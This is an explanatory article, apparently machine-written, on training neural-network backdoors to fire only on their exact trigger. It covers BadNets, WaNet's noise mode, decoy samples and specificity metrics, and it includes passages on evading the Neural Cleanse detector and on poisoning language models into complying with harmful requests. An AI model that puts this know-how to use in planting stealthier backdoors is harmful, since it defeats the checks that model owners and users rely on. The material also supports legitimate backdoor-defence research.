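# Training backdoors to fire only on the exact trigger: noise modes, cross-trigger modes and decoy samples

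## Why do ordinary backdoors fire on inputs that only resemble the trigger?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes the network misbehave when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger might be a small patch in the corner of a photograph, a slight warp of the whole picture, or a phrase in a text. The network behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so its owner sees nothing suspicious in ordinary testing. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. A backdoored classifier usually gives pictures containing the trigger a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, called the target label.

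The network often learns a looser rule than the attacker intended. A network trained to react to a white square may also react to part of the square, or to a square of another shade. Some attackers accept this, while others add training pictures that contain something close to the trigger but keep their correct labels, so that only the exact trigger works. Both the looseness and the remedy follow from how a backdoor is trained into a network.

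### The patch attack

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the attack that later studies most often use as their baseline. Gu and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a small network that classifies the digits with 99.5% accuracy. They copied a random share of the training pictures, added one or more bright pixels to the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave each copy a false label, such as 5 for a picture of a 1. Then they trained the network on the originals and the copies together. A triggered picture with its false label is called a poisoned pair, and the network learns from it in the same way as from a correctly labeled picture.

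The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's output, and clean accuracy is the accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. The attacker wants an ASR near 100%. Clean accuracy should be no lower than that of a network without a backdoor, because it is all a customer sees when checking the network on clean pictures. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, using a single bright pixel as the trigger. In the worst case, the network failed to give the false label on 0.09% of triggered pictures. Its error on clean pictures was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the network without a backdoor.

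BadNets repeated the attack on a detector of US traffic signs, using a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor. BadNets also tested a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it stuck on it, which the network classified as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The photographed note was not a pixel-for-pixel copy of the square in the training data, so this attack already relied on the backdoor firing on an approximate match.

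Gu and colleagues assumed a training-control attacker, who trains the model and then hands it over. Such an attacker can change the learning rate, add terms to the training objective or set the network's weights by hand. A data-only attacker can alter some of the training data but not the training procedure. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, link training-control attackers to firms that outsource training because they lack computing power or expertise, and data-only attackers to firms that buy data or collect it from the internet because they don't have enough. The patch attack needs little more than poisoned data, although Gu and colleagues adjusted the step size and batch size in some runs to get the training to converge.

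### A rule with too few examples

After poisoning, the training set holds clean pictures with true labels and fully triggered pictures with the target label, and nothing in between. Training looks for a network f that makes this total small:

sum over clean pictures of ℓ(f(x), y) + sum over poisoned pictures of ℓ(f(T(x)), t)

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, y the true label of picture x, T(x) the same picture with the trigger on it, and t the target label. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) call the two parts the clean mode and the attack mode, and note that earlier attacks trained only on these two. A picture with half a trigger appears in neither sum, so every model that labels both the clean and the triggered pictures as intended gets the same total penalty, however it labels pictures with half a trigger.

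In the MNIST experiment, Gu and colleagues made sure that the bottom right corner was dark in every clean image, so that no clean digit would set off the backdoor. As a result, a network trained on a pattern of several bright pixels could learn either "these pixels in this arrangement" or "anything bright in that corner", because both rules fit every training example.

Training allows a loose rule, but which rule the network learns depends on what it picks up easily. Attackers tend to choose triggers with strong features, such as a block of random pixels or a fixed pattern. Qiu and colleagues note that a network learns these more readily than the complex features that distinguish a cat from a dog. They attribute both the near-perfect ASR of the classic attacks and the trigger's ability to work despite noise to these strong features. The same tolerance of noise lets an approximate trigger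 activate the backdoor.

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues give a more geometrical account. They define a "backdoor direction" as the difference between a network's average internal activations on triggered pictures and on clean ones. In the networks they examined, moving the activations along this direction strongly raises the target label's score and barely affects the others. Any change to a picture that pushes the activations this way will therefore favour the target label, whether or not a person would see a likeness to the trigger. Many input patterns lead to the same internal region, and after defences cut the original trigger's ASR to the level of random guessing, other patterns still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

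This is good evidence for a shared region but weaker evidence about near misses. Abad and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each picture using access to the network's internals, and drawing the trigger slightly wrong would not produce such a pattern. A standard adversarial attack (a search for small changes that fool a network, backdoored or not) also did about as well.

### Altered triggers that still work

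*PoisHygiene* (Guo, Wang and Liu, 2020), which mainly presents a detector for poisoned networks, gives an early and more direct demonstration. Guo and colleagues put a backdoor triggered by a white four-by-four-pixel square into a digit classifier and a German traffic sign classifier. They then tried a modified square on a modified picture, the original square on a picture unrelated to the training data, and the original square on random noise. The networks returned the target label with high confidence each time. Guo and colleagues concluded that slightly modifying the trigger does not harm the attack. They showed only single pictures, though, which establishes that altered triggers can work but not how often they do.

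Other experiments from the same year suggest that backdoors tolerate some changes to the trigger but not others. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a three-by-three-pixel black and grey square as the trigger. When they moved the square by two or three pixels at test time, ASR fell from 100% to below 50%. Dimming the grey pixels also cut ASR sharply, but brightening them made no difference. Mirroring the whole picture before classification reduced ASR to about 1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. *SFIBA* (2025) also gives a theoretical analysis in which shifting an invisible trigger effectively eliminates the backdoor's effect.

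These results are broadly consistent with the idea that the training data under-determine the rule. The square always appeared in the same place and at the same brightness in the training pictures, so the data didn't fix how far it could move or how bright it could get. Li and colleagues' networks seem to have learned to respond to a square that is at least as bright as the original and in about the same place. An altered trigger that still activates the backdoor is called a fuzzy trigger, and whether a given backdoor has many of them depends on which alterations one tries. Results for language models vary in a similar way. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that some substitute trigger words work, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) finds that how broadly a backdoor generalizes depends on the trigger.

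ASR doesn't measure whether a backdoor also fires on inputs that only resemble the trigger. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lilith* that researchers usually compute it with the training trigger, so a high ASR may mean only that the network memorised that pattern. Two backdoors can both reach 100% even if one fires on a single pattern and the other on thousands. Qiu and colleagues devised a separate score, exclusivity, to measure this difference. It runs from 0 to 1, and an ordinary BadNets patch scored close to 0.

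### What looseness costs the attacker

Loose matching is sometimes useful to an attacker. A backdoor that fires only when every pixel of the trigger is right may fail once the image has been photographed or compressed, and it would probably not have fired in response to the Post-it on the stop sign.

However, a loose backdoor can fire by accident. If something in a user's own picture resembles the trigger, the network returns the target label even though no attacker is present, and the user has a strange error to investigate. Qiu and colleagues describe this unintended activation as a direct consequence of robust triggers.

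The attacker also loses exclusive control of the backdoor. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) tried to take over backdoored classifiers without knowing the trigger or seeing the training data. They put a noise-removing network in front of the classifier, averaged its outputs over many noisy copies of a picture, and searched for changes to the picture that would fool this smoothed version. The changed pictures contained conspicuous patches of colour related to the hidden trigger. A person then picked out a patch, or just its colour, and pasted it onto new pictures as a substitute trigger.

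On a five-class classifier with a BadNets backdoor, the best substitute trigger reached an attack success rate of 89.2%, compared with 72.6% for the attacker's own trigger. The method did not break clean classifiers, which suggests it exploited the backdoor rather than a weakness common to all networks. Five participants with basic knowledge of machine learning and no familiarity with backdoors built patches that worked 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% of the time on clean ones. The method needs patch-like triggers, and Sun and colleagues say it does not carry over directly to warps or blended images.

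### Trigger inversion

For an attacker who wants to stay hidden, the most serious problem with a loose backdoor is that it leaves a trace a defender can find. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, uses that trace to test for backdoors. Its method is the standard example of trigger inversion, a defence that searches by optimization for a small pattern that sends inputs to one label. Making a clean network label pictures of every kind as, say, "stop sign" takes a large change to the pictures. In a backdoored network, a change no larger than the trigger is enough, but only for the target label. The defender has the finished network and some correctly labelled clean pictures, and proceeds as follows.

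1. The defender picks a label t and looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m, where the mask sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The altered picture is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. The search minimizes ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ|m| over the clean pictures. The first term rewards patterns that produce label t, and the second penalizes large masks, with |m| the sum of all mask values. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ during the search so that more than 99% of the pictures end up with label t.
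2. The defender repeats this for every label, which yields one candidate trigger per label.
3. The defender compares the mask sizes. The anomaly index of a label is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. An index above 2 on the small side marks the label as a likely target.

Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every backdoored network and below 2 for every clean one. The test also wrongly flagged some individual labels, including 23 of the 1,283 in a face recognition network. The full search on that network took 5.2 hours on one graphics card.

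The recovered triggers show that a backdoor can fire without the full original trigger. On the digit network, the original trigger had a mask size of 16 and the recovered one 12. On PubFig, a face recognition task, the sizes were 576 and 171. Yet all the recovered triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) above 97.5%, slightly better than the originals. Wang and colleagues offer two reasons for the mismatch: the network "may not learn the exact shape and color" of the trigger, and the search removes pixels that it can do without. The second reason partly depends on the first, since the search could drop two thirds of the PubFig patch only because the backdoor fired without those pixels.

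An exact trigger would not automatically defeat this test, because a small trigger is still a small pattern that works, and the search could in principle find it. But the search improves a patch gradually, guided by how much a partly formed patch already raises the target label's score. If partly formed patches had no effect, the search would have much less to guide it.

### Decoys

An attacker can make the network learn a narrower rule by supplying examples that ordinary poisoning leaves out. A near-trigger input carries something close but not identical to the trigger, or the right trigger on the wrong input. A decoy is a near-trigger input placed in the training data with its true label. Papers also call it a cover, negative, noise or regularization sample. Decoys add a third sum to the training total, ℓ(f(N(x)), y), where N(x) is the picture with the near-trigger on it. A network that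 has learned to respond to anything bright in that corner gets the decoys wrong, so training pushes it towards a narrower rule.

The simplest decoy carries a complete but altered trigger. The attacker changes the pattern's shape or colour, or warps the picture in a different way. Another kind carries only part of the trigger. Qiu and colleagues make theirs by hiding a random portion of the patch, 20% by default, and keeping the true label. Training on either kind narrows the range of patterns that activate the backdoor.

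Nguyen and Tran consider a single trigger for all images a weakness, because a defender can estimate it and confirm the guess on any set of clean images. So their attack trains a second network to generate a separate trigger for each image. Their decoy is one image stamped with the intact trigger made for another, and it keeps its true label, so the backdoored network has to learn which trigger belongs to which image.

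Each type of decoy excludes only the loose rules it contradicts. A network trained on decoy patches with missing pieces still has no example of a complete patch three pixels too far to the left, so it may fire on one.

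## How is trigger specificity measured?

How specific a backdoor appears depends on which near-triggers a researcher tests. Four of the measures in use count the network's responses to a family of near-trigger inputs fixed in advance. A fifth, exclusivity, is found by searching for the most heavily altered trigger that still activates the backdoor.

### Counting what near-triggers do

The most direct test alters the trigger and puts it on ordinary test inputs. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) does this for a backdoor whose trigger is a slight warp of the whole picture. A warping field, M, sets how far and in which direction the content moves at each pixel, and every triggered picture uses the same M. To make a near-trigger, Nguyen and Tran add a random number between −1 and 1 to each entry of M. Noise accuracy is the share of test pictures warped this way that the network labels correctly.

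Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) apply a similar test to language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. One of their backdoors makes a model switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. They replace the phrase with a "similar-looking but distinct trigger" and define near-trigger accuracy as the share of cases in which the model continues in English. For another backdoor, which makes a chat model comply with harmful requests, it is the share of cases in which the model refuses.

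When a trigger is made of several ordinary words, a user may type part of it by chance, which might set off the backdoor. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) measure this risk with the false triggered rate. They insert a fragment of the trigger into every test text whose true label is not the target label, and count the share that the network then assigns to the target label. The rate for the whole trigger is the average over the fragments that people would plausibly write.

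In practice they average over five fragments picked by hand. For one backdoor trained without decoys in a film-review classifier, the average was 75.6% with three fragments, 63.9% with five and 64.4% with nine, so they judged five to be enough. They insert the fragments into the test texts because few texts already contain any given fragment.

In Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack, each picture has its own trigger. They measure specificity with cross-trigger accuracy, which is the share of test pictures the classifier labels correctly when each carries the unaltered trigger of another, randomly chosen picture.

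### Reading the scores

All four rates should be reported with the attack success rate, because a network with no backdoor does well on them too. They also need a baseline, because noise accuracy and cross-trigger accuracy count every wrong label as a failure, including mistakes the network would have made without any trigger. On a set of celebrity faces, WaNet's noise accuracy was 76.7%, only 2.3 points below its clean accuracy of 79.0%.

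The gap between cross-trigger accuracy and clean accuracy is a better guide, but it doesn't show which wrong labels the extra misclassified images received. On CIFAR-10, the input-aware attack's cross-trigger accuracy was 6.5 points below its clean accuracy. The backdoor may have fired on those images, or the unfamiliar pattern may have caused ordinary errors, such as confusing a cat with a dog. Telling these explanations apart requires counting how many images were classified as the target label.

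A network that gives every triggered picture the target label still has a cross-trigger accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10, because a tenth of the test pictures belong to the target class. A score of 10% therefore means complete failure. Nguyen and Tran got about that score when they left cross-trigger decoys out of training.

The false triggered rate counts only target labels, which avoids the first problem, but it is above zero even for a model with no backdoor. When Yang and colleagues inserted the full trigger or one of three fragments into test reviews, a film review classifier with no backdoor gave the target label to between 5.8% and 6.9% of them. The 8.35% they report for a backdoor trained with decoys is only about two points higher.

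The fragments' average rate also hides a lot of variation. The 63.9% for the backdoor without decoys is the average of five fragments whose rates range from 12.3% to 94.4%. How often people write the fragments with the highest rates is what matters to a user, but the average weights all five equally.

Near-trigger accuracy is hard to compare across studies because its definition requires a similar-looking substitute for the trigger but doesn't fix how similar it must be. Changing one letter of a phrase is a much harder test than changing a word. One of the chat models that Souly and colleagues poisoned scored 93%, but that figure can't be compared with 93% from a study whose substitutes were more or less similar to the trigger. The measure is still informative within a single study. In some of Souly and colleagues' runs, poisoning lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat but left clean accuracy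 unchanged, so testing only clean accuracy would have missed the misfires.

### Tests that resemble the training data

A more serious problem arises when the near-triggers in the test are generated the same way as the decoys in training. A good score then shows only that the network has learned to reject near-triggers generated that way, and the network may still fire on others.

Noise accuracy is the clearest case of a test that resembles the training, since WaNet's decoys and its test pictures both carry the trigger warp M plus random numbers. M is smooth because Nguyen and Tran interpolate it from a coarse four-by-four grid of points, but the random numbers differ from pixel to pixel and make the altered warp jagged. A network could therefore score well by rejecting jagged warps while still firing on a different smooth one. Some altered versions of the trigger do work. When the researchers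 used a phone to photograph 50 triggered pictures on a screen, the attack succeeded on 96% of the photographs. This tolerance is useful to an attacker, but it also shows that a network with high noise accuracy can still fire on altered triggers.

Cross-trigger accuracy has the same weakness, since training and testing both pair pictures at random. On CIFAR-10, nine out of ten random partners come from a different class, so most of the mismatches are large. A trigger made for almost the same picture, such as the next frame of a video, would be a harder test. The measure also does not test damaged triggers on the right picture. After a smoothing filter blurred the triggered CIFAR-10 pictures, the model still gave more than 99% of them the target label.

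The training decoys and test inputs overlap less closely for the false triggered rate. Yang and colleagues want their backdoor to fire only when three chosen words all appear, so each decoy contains two of the three, scattered through a text. The test fragments differ from the decoys in that they are proper sentences. But every fragment in the film review test contains only one or two of the three words, so the training data already included either that combination or a larger one with a correct label.

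The rate also covers only fragments. The same backdoor fired about 96% of the time on three reworded sentences that contained all three words. Yang and colleagues rightly present this as flexibility for the attacker. But because the words are common, an innocent reviewer could also set off the backdoor with a sentence of their own, and no fragment test would count that.

Souly and colleagues' test does not have this problem because they trained without decoys. A fairer test for an attack that does use decoys would include near-triggers of a kind the attacker did not train on.

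### Exclusivity

Qiu and colleagues measure a distance, so they don't have to choose a test set. Let t be the trigger's pixel values and t + δ an altered trigger. The size of the alteration, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Their score compares two such sizes.

The perturbation boundary, δb, is the largest alteration that the permitted pixel values allow:

δb = tmax − round((t − tmin)/(tmax − tmin))·(tmax − tmin) − t

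Here tmin and tmax are the lowest and highest permitted values. The formula moves each value to the farther end of the range. With a range from 0 to 1, 0.2 becomes 1 and 0.9 becomes 0.

The trigger upper bound, ‖δmax‖, is the size of the largest alteration after which the trigger still activates the backdoor. In other words, it is the distance from the original trigger to the most remote fuzzy trigger. With N as the number of values in the trigger, exclusivity is

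Excl = 1 − (‖δmax‖/‖δb‖)^((tmax − tmin)√N)

The score is 0 if the backdoor still fires after the largest possible alteration (a ratio of 1), and 1 if no altered trigger works (a ratio of 0). The exponent allows for triggers with different numbers of pixels and different ranges of values. Qiu and colleagues compute the score for 100 triggered pictures by default and report the average.

### Searching for the largest alteration

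Nobody can calculate ‖δmax‖ exactly for a network of realistic size, so Qiu and colleagues estimate it by optimization. Their first version looked for the δ that minimizes

−log p − λ‖δ‖

where p is the probability that the network gives to the target label when the picture carries the altered trigger. The first term keeps the backdoor firing, the second rewards larger alterations, and λ sets the balance between them. This often got stuck. The second term rewards growth in any direction, including directions in which the backdoor soon stops working, and a fixed λ was hard to choose well.

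The final version minimizes

−log p + λ‖δb − δ‖

The second term now guides the search by pulling δ towards the perturbation boundary. The weight λ stays at a small value, such as 0.1, for the first half of the steps. In the second half, each step adds to λ the target label's rescaled probability minus the highest rescaled probability of any other label.

While the network still predicts the target label, this difference is positive, so λ grows and moves the trigger further from its original form. If another label scores higher, the difference is negative and λ shrinks, so the first term has more influence and can restore the backdoor's response. The search should therefore end close to the point where the backdoor stops firing. The size of δ at the last step is the estimate of ‖δmax‖.

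### A worked example

Qiu and colleagues tested the two refinements by removing each in turn. They ran each version of the search on three CIFAR-10 networks whose backdoor trigger was a 6×6 patch of random pixels. The first network had an ordinary backdoor, the second was also trained on decoys, and the third was trained on decoys with an extra loss term. With both refinements, the upper bounds were 7.76, 6.68 and 6.36.

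Turning these into scores requires the boundary and the constants in the exponent, so the values here are a reconstruction. A six-by-six patch in three colours has N = 108 values. With a range of 1, the exponent is √108, or about 10.4. The ordinary backdoor's reported score is 0, so its upper bound of 7.76 should equal the boundary. This is plausible, since a patch of 108 random values between 0 and 1 would have a boundary of about 7.9 on average.

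For the network trained on decoys, the ratio is 6.68/7.76 = 0.861. Raising this to the power 10.4 gives 0.21, so exclusivity is 0.79. With the extra loss term, the ratio is 0.820 and exclusivity is 0.87. The reported averages are 84.55% and 87.09%. The second matches the calculated value well. The first is a few points higher than calculated, but an upper bound of 6.48 instead of 6.68 would close that gap.

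The table gives the upper bound from each version of the search, with the reconstructed exclusivity in brackets.

| Version of the search | Ordinary backdoor | With decoys | Decoys and extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither refinement | 5.13 (0.99) | 6.19 (0.90) | 6.09 (0.92) |
| Changing weight only | 5.13 (0.99) | 6.41 (0.86) | 6.12 (0.92) |
| Guiding direction only | 7.76 (0.00) | 6.39 (0.87) | 6.21 (0.90) |
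| Both | 7.76 (0.00) | 6.68 (0.79) | 6.36 (0.87) |

With decoys, the radius within which altered triggers can work fell by only 14%, but the score rose by about 80 points. The score changed so much because its formula raises a ratio to roughly the tenth power, which turns a small reduction into a large one. The network that scored 84.55% apparently still fired on a patch that was 86% as far from the original as any patch can be, even though that score suggests a backdoor that tolerates almost no change to its trigger.

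A steep scale makes some sense, because in 108 dimensions a ball with a 14% smaller radius has less than a millionth of the volume. A modest cut in radius may therefore remove nearly all the patches that could work. But √N corresponds to neither the radius nor the volume, and Qiu and colleagues do not derive it. It is safer to use the score to rank backdoors with the same trigger than to read it as a percentage of exactness.

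### Limits of the exclusivity score

Even a ranking depends on how good the search is. If the search stops early, the measured radius is too small and the backdoor looks more exact than it is. In the reconstruction, the version with neither refinement gives the ordinary backdoor 0.99 and the one trained on decoys 0.90, which is the wrong order. The refinements corrected this for the ordinary backdoor, whose upper bound can't exceed the boundary. The networks trained on decoys have no such check, and a better search might find working triggers further out. Qiu and colleagues describe their score as an estimate and call for more accurate methods.

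Comparisons between trigger types are harder still. A faint trigger spread over a whole CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If they range from −0.05 to 0.05, the exponent is about 5.5, and the 14% reduction that gave the patch a score of 0.79 would give this trigger only 0.56. Qiu and colleagues report a score of about 22% for an invisible trigger of roughly this kind without decoys, against 0 for the patch. They attribute the higher score partly to the narrow range of values, which leaves less room for fuzzy triggers, and partly to the trigger being different for each picture. By their own formula, however, a narrower range lowers the score for any given ratio. The patch's score also varies by task. An ordinary patch backdoor scored 0 on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, but 34% on a set of pictures in 200 classes.

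A single radius gives the distance to the farthest altered trigger that works, not the number that work, so one unusual pattern far from the original can lower the score. The search also never tests a shifted patch, because it changes pixel values only where the trigger already is.

The search also doesn't separate the backdoor from the network's ordinary weaknesses, because it adjusts the patch for each picture, much as an adversarial attack does. Running the search on a clean network would show how much of the radius is unrelated to the trigger, but Qiu and colleagues list no exclusivity scores for their clean networks.

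## What does WaNet's noise mode teach the network?

WaNet's decoys are images distorted with a noisy version of the trigger warp, and Nguyen and Tran call training on them the noise mode. They added it because networks trained without it reached a high attack success rate but seemed to recognise something other than the warp.

### How the warp is built

Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker controls training and fixes the warping field M beforehand. For each pixel in the warped image, M gives the position in the original image to take the colour from. That position usually falls between pixels, so the program blends the colours of the nearest ones.

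1. Place a k×k grid of control points evenly over the picture, and draw two random numbers between −1 and 1 for each point, one for the horizontal shift and one for the vertical.
2. Divide all the numbers by their mean absolute value, so that the average size is 1, and multiply them by a strength s.
3. Interpolate smoothly between the control points to get a shift for every pixel.
4. Clip any shift that would reach outside the picture.

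The formula is M = φ(↑(ψ(rand(k, k, 2)) × s)), where ψ is the rescaling, ↑ the interpolation and φ the clipping. Nguyen and Tran use k = 4 and s = 0.5, so 32 random numbers determine the whole trigger. On a 32×32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture, interpolation turns these numbers into 2,048 shifts.

These shifts are tiny. RUSSS's *FeatureRE* (2022), the code for a backdoor detector, includes a WaNet training script with the same settings. In that script, the average shift at a control point is about a quarter of a pixel along each axis. Nguyen and Tran explained the attack to 40 people and showed them 25 traffic signs, each with and without the warp. The participants misjudged 28% of the pictures, compared with at most 7.7% for four earlier attacks.

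Using a smooth, uneven warp also makes the backdoor less likely to fire by accident. If the trigger were a plain tilt or a change of perspective, an ordinary photograph taken from another angle could contain it.

M is fixed, but the pixel changes it causes depend on the picture because the warp only moves existing pixels. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) therefore class the trigger as dynamic in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*. They also list WaNet among the attacks that need control of training.

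### Clean, attack and noise pictures

During training, each picture x with true label y goes into one of three modes at random:

| Mode | Probability | Picture | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − ρa − ρn | x | y |
| Attack | ρa | W(x, M) | c(y) |
| Noise | ρn | W(x, M + R) | y |

W(x, M) is the image warped with M, c(y) is the label the attacker wants, and R is a set of random numbers, one for each entry of M. Nguyen and Tran set ρa to 0.1 and ρn to 0.2, so each pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images uses about 5,000 attack images, 10,000 noise images and 35,000 clean ones. About 500 of the attack images already belong to the target class, so about 4,500 have a false label.

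The RUSSS script fixes the number of pictures per batch in each mode instead of drawing a mode for each picture. In a batch of 128, it warps 12 pictures with M, gives 24 the noisy warp and leaves 92 clean. It trains on a random 95% of CIFAR-10, so each pass has about 4,450 attack, 8,900 noise and 34,100 clean pictures. The script draws new noise for every decoy and reshuffles the pictures for every pass, so a picture can be clean in one pass and a decoy in the next.

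Nguyen and Tran call the noise Gaussian in their text, but their equation limits each number to the range −1 to 1. The RUSSS script draws uniformly from that range, which limits each shift to just under half a pixel along each axis. Gaussian noise would occasionally move a pixel much further, making some decoys easier to tell from the trigger.

### Why the shortcut stops paying

Without noise mode, every warped picture in the training data has the target label. The network can pick out these pictures by any trace that warping leaves, without learning which way M moves the content. Nguyen and Tran report that their networks instead relied on what they call pixel-level artefacts.

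They don't identify the artefacts, but blending is a likely source. A pixel that takes its colour from a quarter of a pixel to the side becomes a mix of three quarters its own colour and one quarter its neighbour's, which halves the contrast of stripes one pixel wide. Almost any small warp blurs a picture in a similar way, whatever its direction. Blur is probably not the full explanation, at least for the RUSSS script, because that script rotates some pictures after the warping step, including clean ones, and rotation also blends pixels.

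The decoys contain much the same traces but keep their true labels. Without noise mode, a network that gave every warped image the target label would make no mistakes on the training data. With noise mode, it would mislabel about 9,000 of the 10,000 decoys in each pass, since only about 1,000 of them belong to the target class. A network that ignored the warp would make only 4,500 mistakes. To do better than that, the network has to find some difference between M and M plus noise.

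The network could tell decoys from triggered images by the decoys' jaggedness alone, and this is the main difference between them, because the noise mostly cancels out over a larger area. On CIFAR-10 there are about 64 pixels to each control point, and the average of 64 independent shifts is typically an eighth as large as a single shift. At s = 0.5, the shifts at the control points are about as large as the noise, so a decoy still contains the trigger's smooth warp, altered by roughly an eighth, with jitter on top.

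The network could therefore still fire on other smooth warps. Training with decoys made from fresh smooth fields would rule this out. Nguyen and Tran state that the prediction should stay correct under a random field other than M, which would cover these decoys. They chose to add noise to M because it made training more effective, but they give no figures for the alternative.

The RUSSS script even trains the backdoor to fire on some fields other than M. It crops, rotates and mirrors pictures after warping them. Mirroring an attack picture gives the same result as mirroring the original photograph and then warping it with the mirror image of M, and the picture keeps its target label. A network trained this way should therefore also fire on the mirror image of M. Nguyen and Tran used the same three alterations on CIFAR-10 but don't state whether they applied them before or after the warp.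 They write in their conference slides that noise mode is there to "guarantee the uniqueness of warping field", but these decoys can't guarantee that.

### Accuracy with noise mode

Nguyen and Tran tested two versions of the attack. In the all-to-one version, every triggered picture should get the same target label. In the all-to-all version, each one should get the label after its true one, so a triggered 3 should be labeled 4. The figures are percentages, and "noise" means noise accuracy.

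| Dataset | Clean, all-to-one | Attack, all-to-one | Noise, all-to-one | Clean, all-to-all | Attack, all-to-all | Noise, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.52 | 99.86 | 98.20 | 99.44 | 95.90 | 94.34 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 94.15 | 99.55 | 93.55 | 94.43 | 93.36 | 91.47 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 98.97 | 98.78 | 98.01 | 99.39 | 98.31 | 98.96 |
| CelebA (faces) | 78.99 | 99.33 | 76.74 | 78.73 | 78.58 | 76.12 |

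In the all-to-one version, the networks clearly distinguish the trigger from the noisy warp. The CIFAR-10 network mislabeled 6.45% of the noise pictures and 5.85% of the clean ones. Even if the backdoor caused every error on the noise pictures, it would have fired on only about 7% of those from outside the target class.

In an all-to-all attack, the network has to recognise the true class before it can give the next one, so its ASR can hardly exceed its clean accuracy. The lower all-to-all ASRs are therefore mostly less of a weakness than they look. On CelebA, ASR and clean accuracy are almost equal. MNIST is the exception, with ASR 3.5 points below clean accuracy and noise accuracy 5.1 points below, so the network has more trouble separating the trigger from its decoys there. This may be because most of a digit image is flat background, which a warp leaves unchanged.

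Nguyen and Tran also trained eight CIFAR-10 networks, each with its own random field. Clean accuracy averaged 94.42% (±0.08), ASR 99.40% (±0.21) and noise accuracy 93.16% (±0.43), so the method evidently doesn't depend on an unusually favorable field. The average gap between clean and noise accuracy was 1.26 points, about double the 0.60 in the main results, so the main CIFAR-10 figures make the backdoor look slightly more selective than it usually was.

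The warp's strength matters more than the particular warping field. When Nguyen and Tran made s or k small, the attack success rate fell while clean and noise accuracy stayed stable. At small values, a triggered picture looks almost the same as a clean one, and since only a tenth of the pictures are triggered, the network treats their false labels as mistakes in the data.

Nguyen and Tran don't report noise accuracy for a network trained without noise mode, so it isn't clear how much of the selectivity comes from the decoys. Jitter might disrupt the backdoor even without them. They also tested each of the eight networks only with its own field. Testing each network with the other seven fields would have shown directly whether it had learned M or smooth warps in general.

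### Neural Cleanse with and without noise mode

Nguyen and Tran's direct evidence for the effect of noise mode comes from Neural Cleanse, the defence that searches for a small patch that sends pictures to one label. Networks trained with and without noise mode had similar clean accuracy and ASR, but Neural Cleanse flagged only those trained without it as backdoored.

The patches that the search found are more informative than the verdicts. For the CIFAR-10 label "airplane", a network with no backdoor needed a large patch roughly in the shape of an aeroplane. The backdoored network trained without noise mode needed only a few scattered points. With noise mode, the patch looked like the clean network's. Nguyen and Tran found the same contrast on MNIST and GTSRB, and for a second target label. They left out CelebA because the patches there were too sparse and small to interpret, even for clean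 networks.

A few fixed points had much the same effect as the warp, even though they don't move any part of a picture. The network trained without noise mode must have been responding to something that a handful of altered pixels can imitate. This supports Nguyen and Tran's claim about artefacts, and it shows that other patterns can activate a backdoor trained on a warp.

Noise mode must have been what let WaNet evade Neural Cleanse. The networks trained without it also had a warp as their trigger, and Neural Cleanse caught them. This undercuts the WaNet paper's explanation, which attributes the evasion to warping being a different mechanism from a patch.

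Passing Neural Cleanse does not show what noise mode taught the network. The test looks for patches, so a network that fired on every smooth warp could pass as easily as one that fired only on M. Noise mode may also make the network less sensitive to scattered pixel changes of any kind, because it gives a fifth of the training pictures random jitter and a true label. Adding the same jitter to unwarped pictures would test this. If networks trained that way also passed, the decoys would not need to resemble the trigger.

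Later software includes the decoys in the attack. In *attack.Wanet*, the WaNet implementation in the public benchmark BackdoorBench, the "cross_ratio" setting controls a share of extra samples in each batch. The RUSSS script uses the same name for the ratio of noise pictures to attack pictures. Results for "WaNet" may therefore differ between studies that use different values for this setting.

RUSSS also argues that searching for a fixed pattern in the picture fails when the trigger's pixel changes vary. It proposes searching the network's internal activations instead, where triggered pictures should share a pattern even when their pixels have little in common. If so, noise mode could remove the shortcut that a patch search exploits without removing the shared pattern in the activations.

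### BppAttack's negatives

Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, also train on negative examples, but of a different kind. Their trigger is a reduction in colour depth. An ordinary picture stores each colour value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, and the trigger rounds it to one of the 32 levels that 5 bits allow:

T(x) = round(x/255 × 31)/31 × 255

A value of 100, for example, becomes about 98.7. This step moves no value by more than about four levels. The attacker then spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, a technique called dithering, to hide visible bands of colour.

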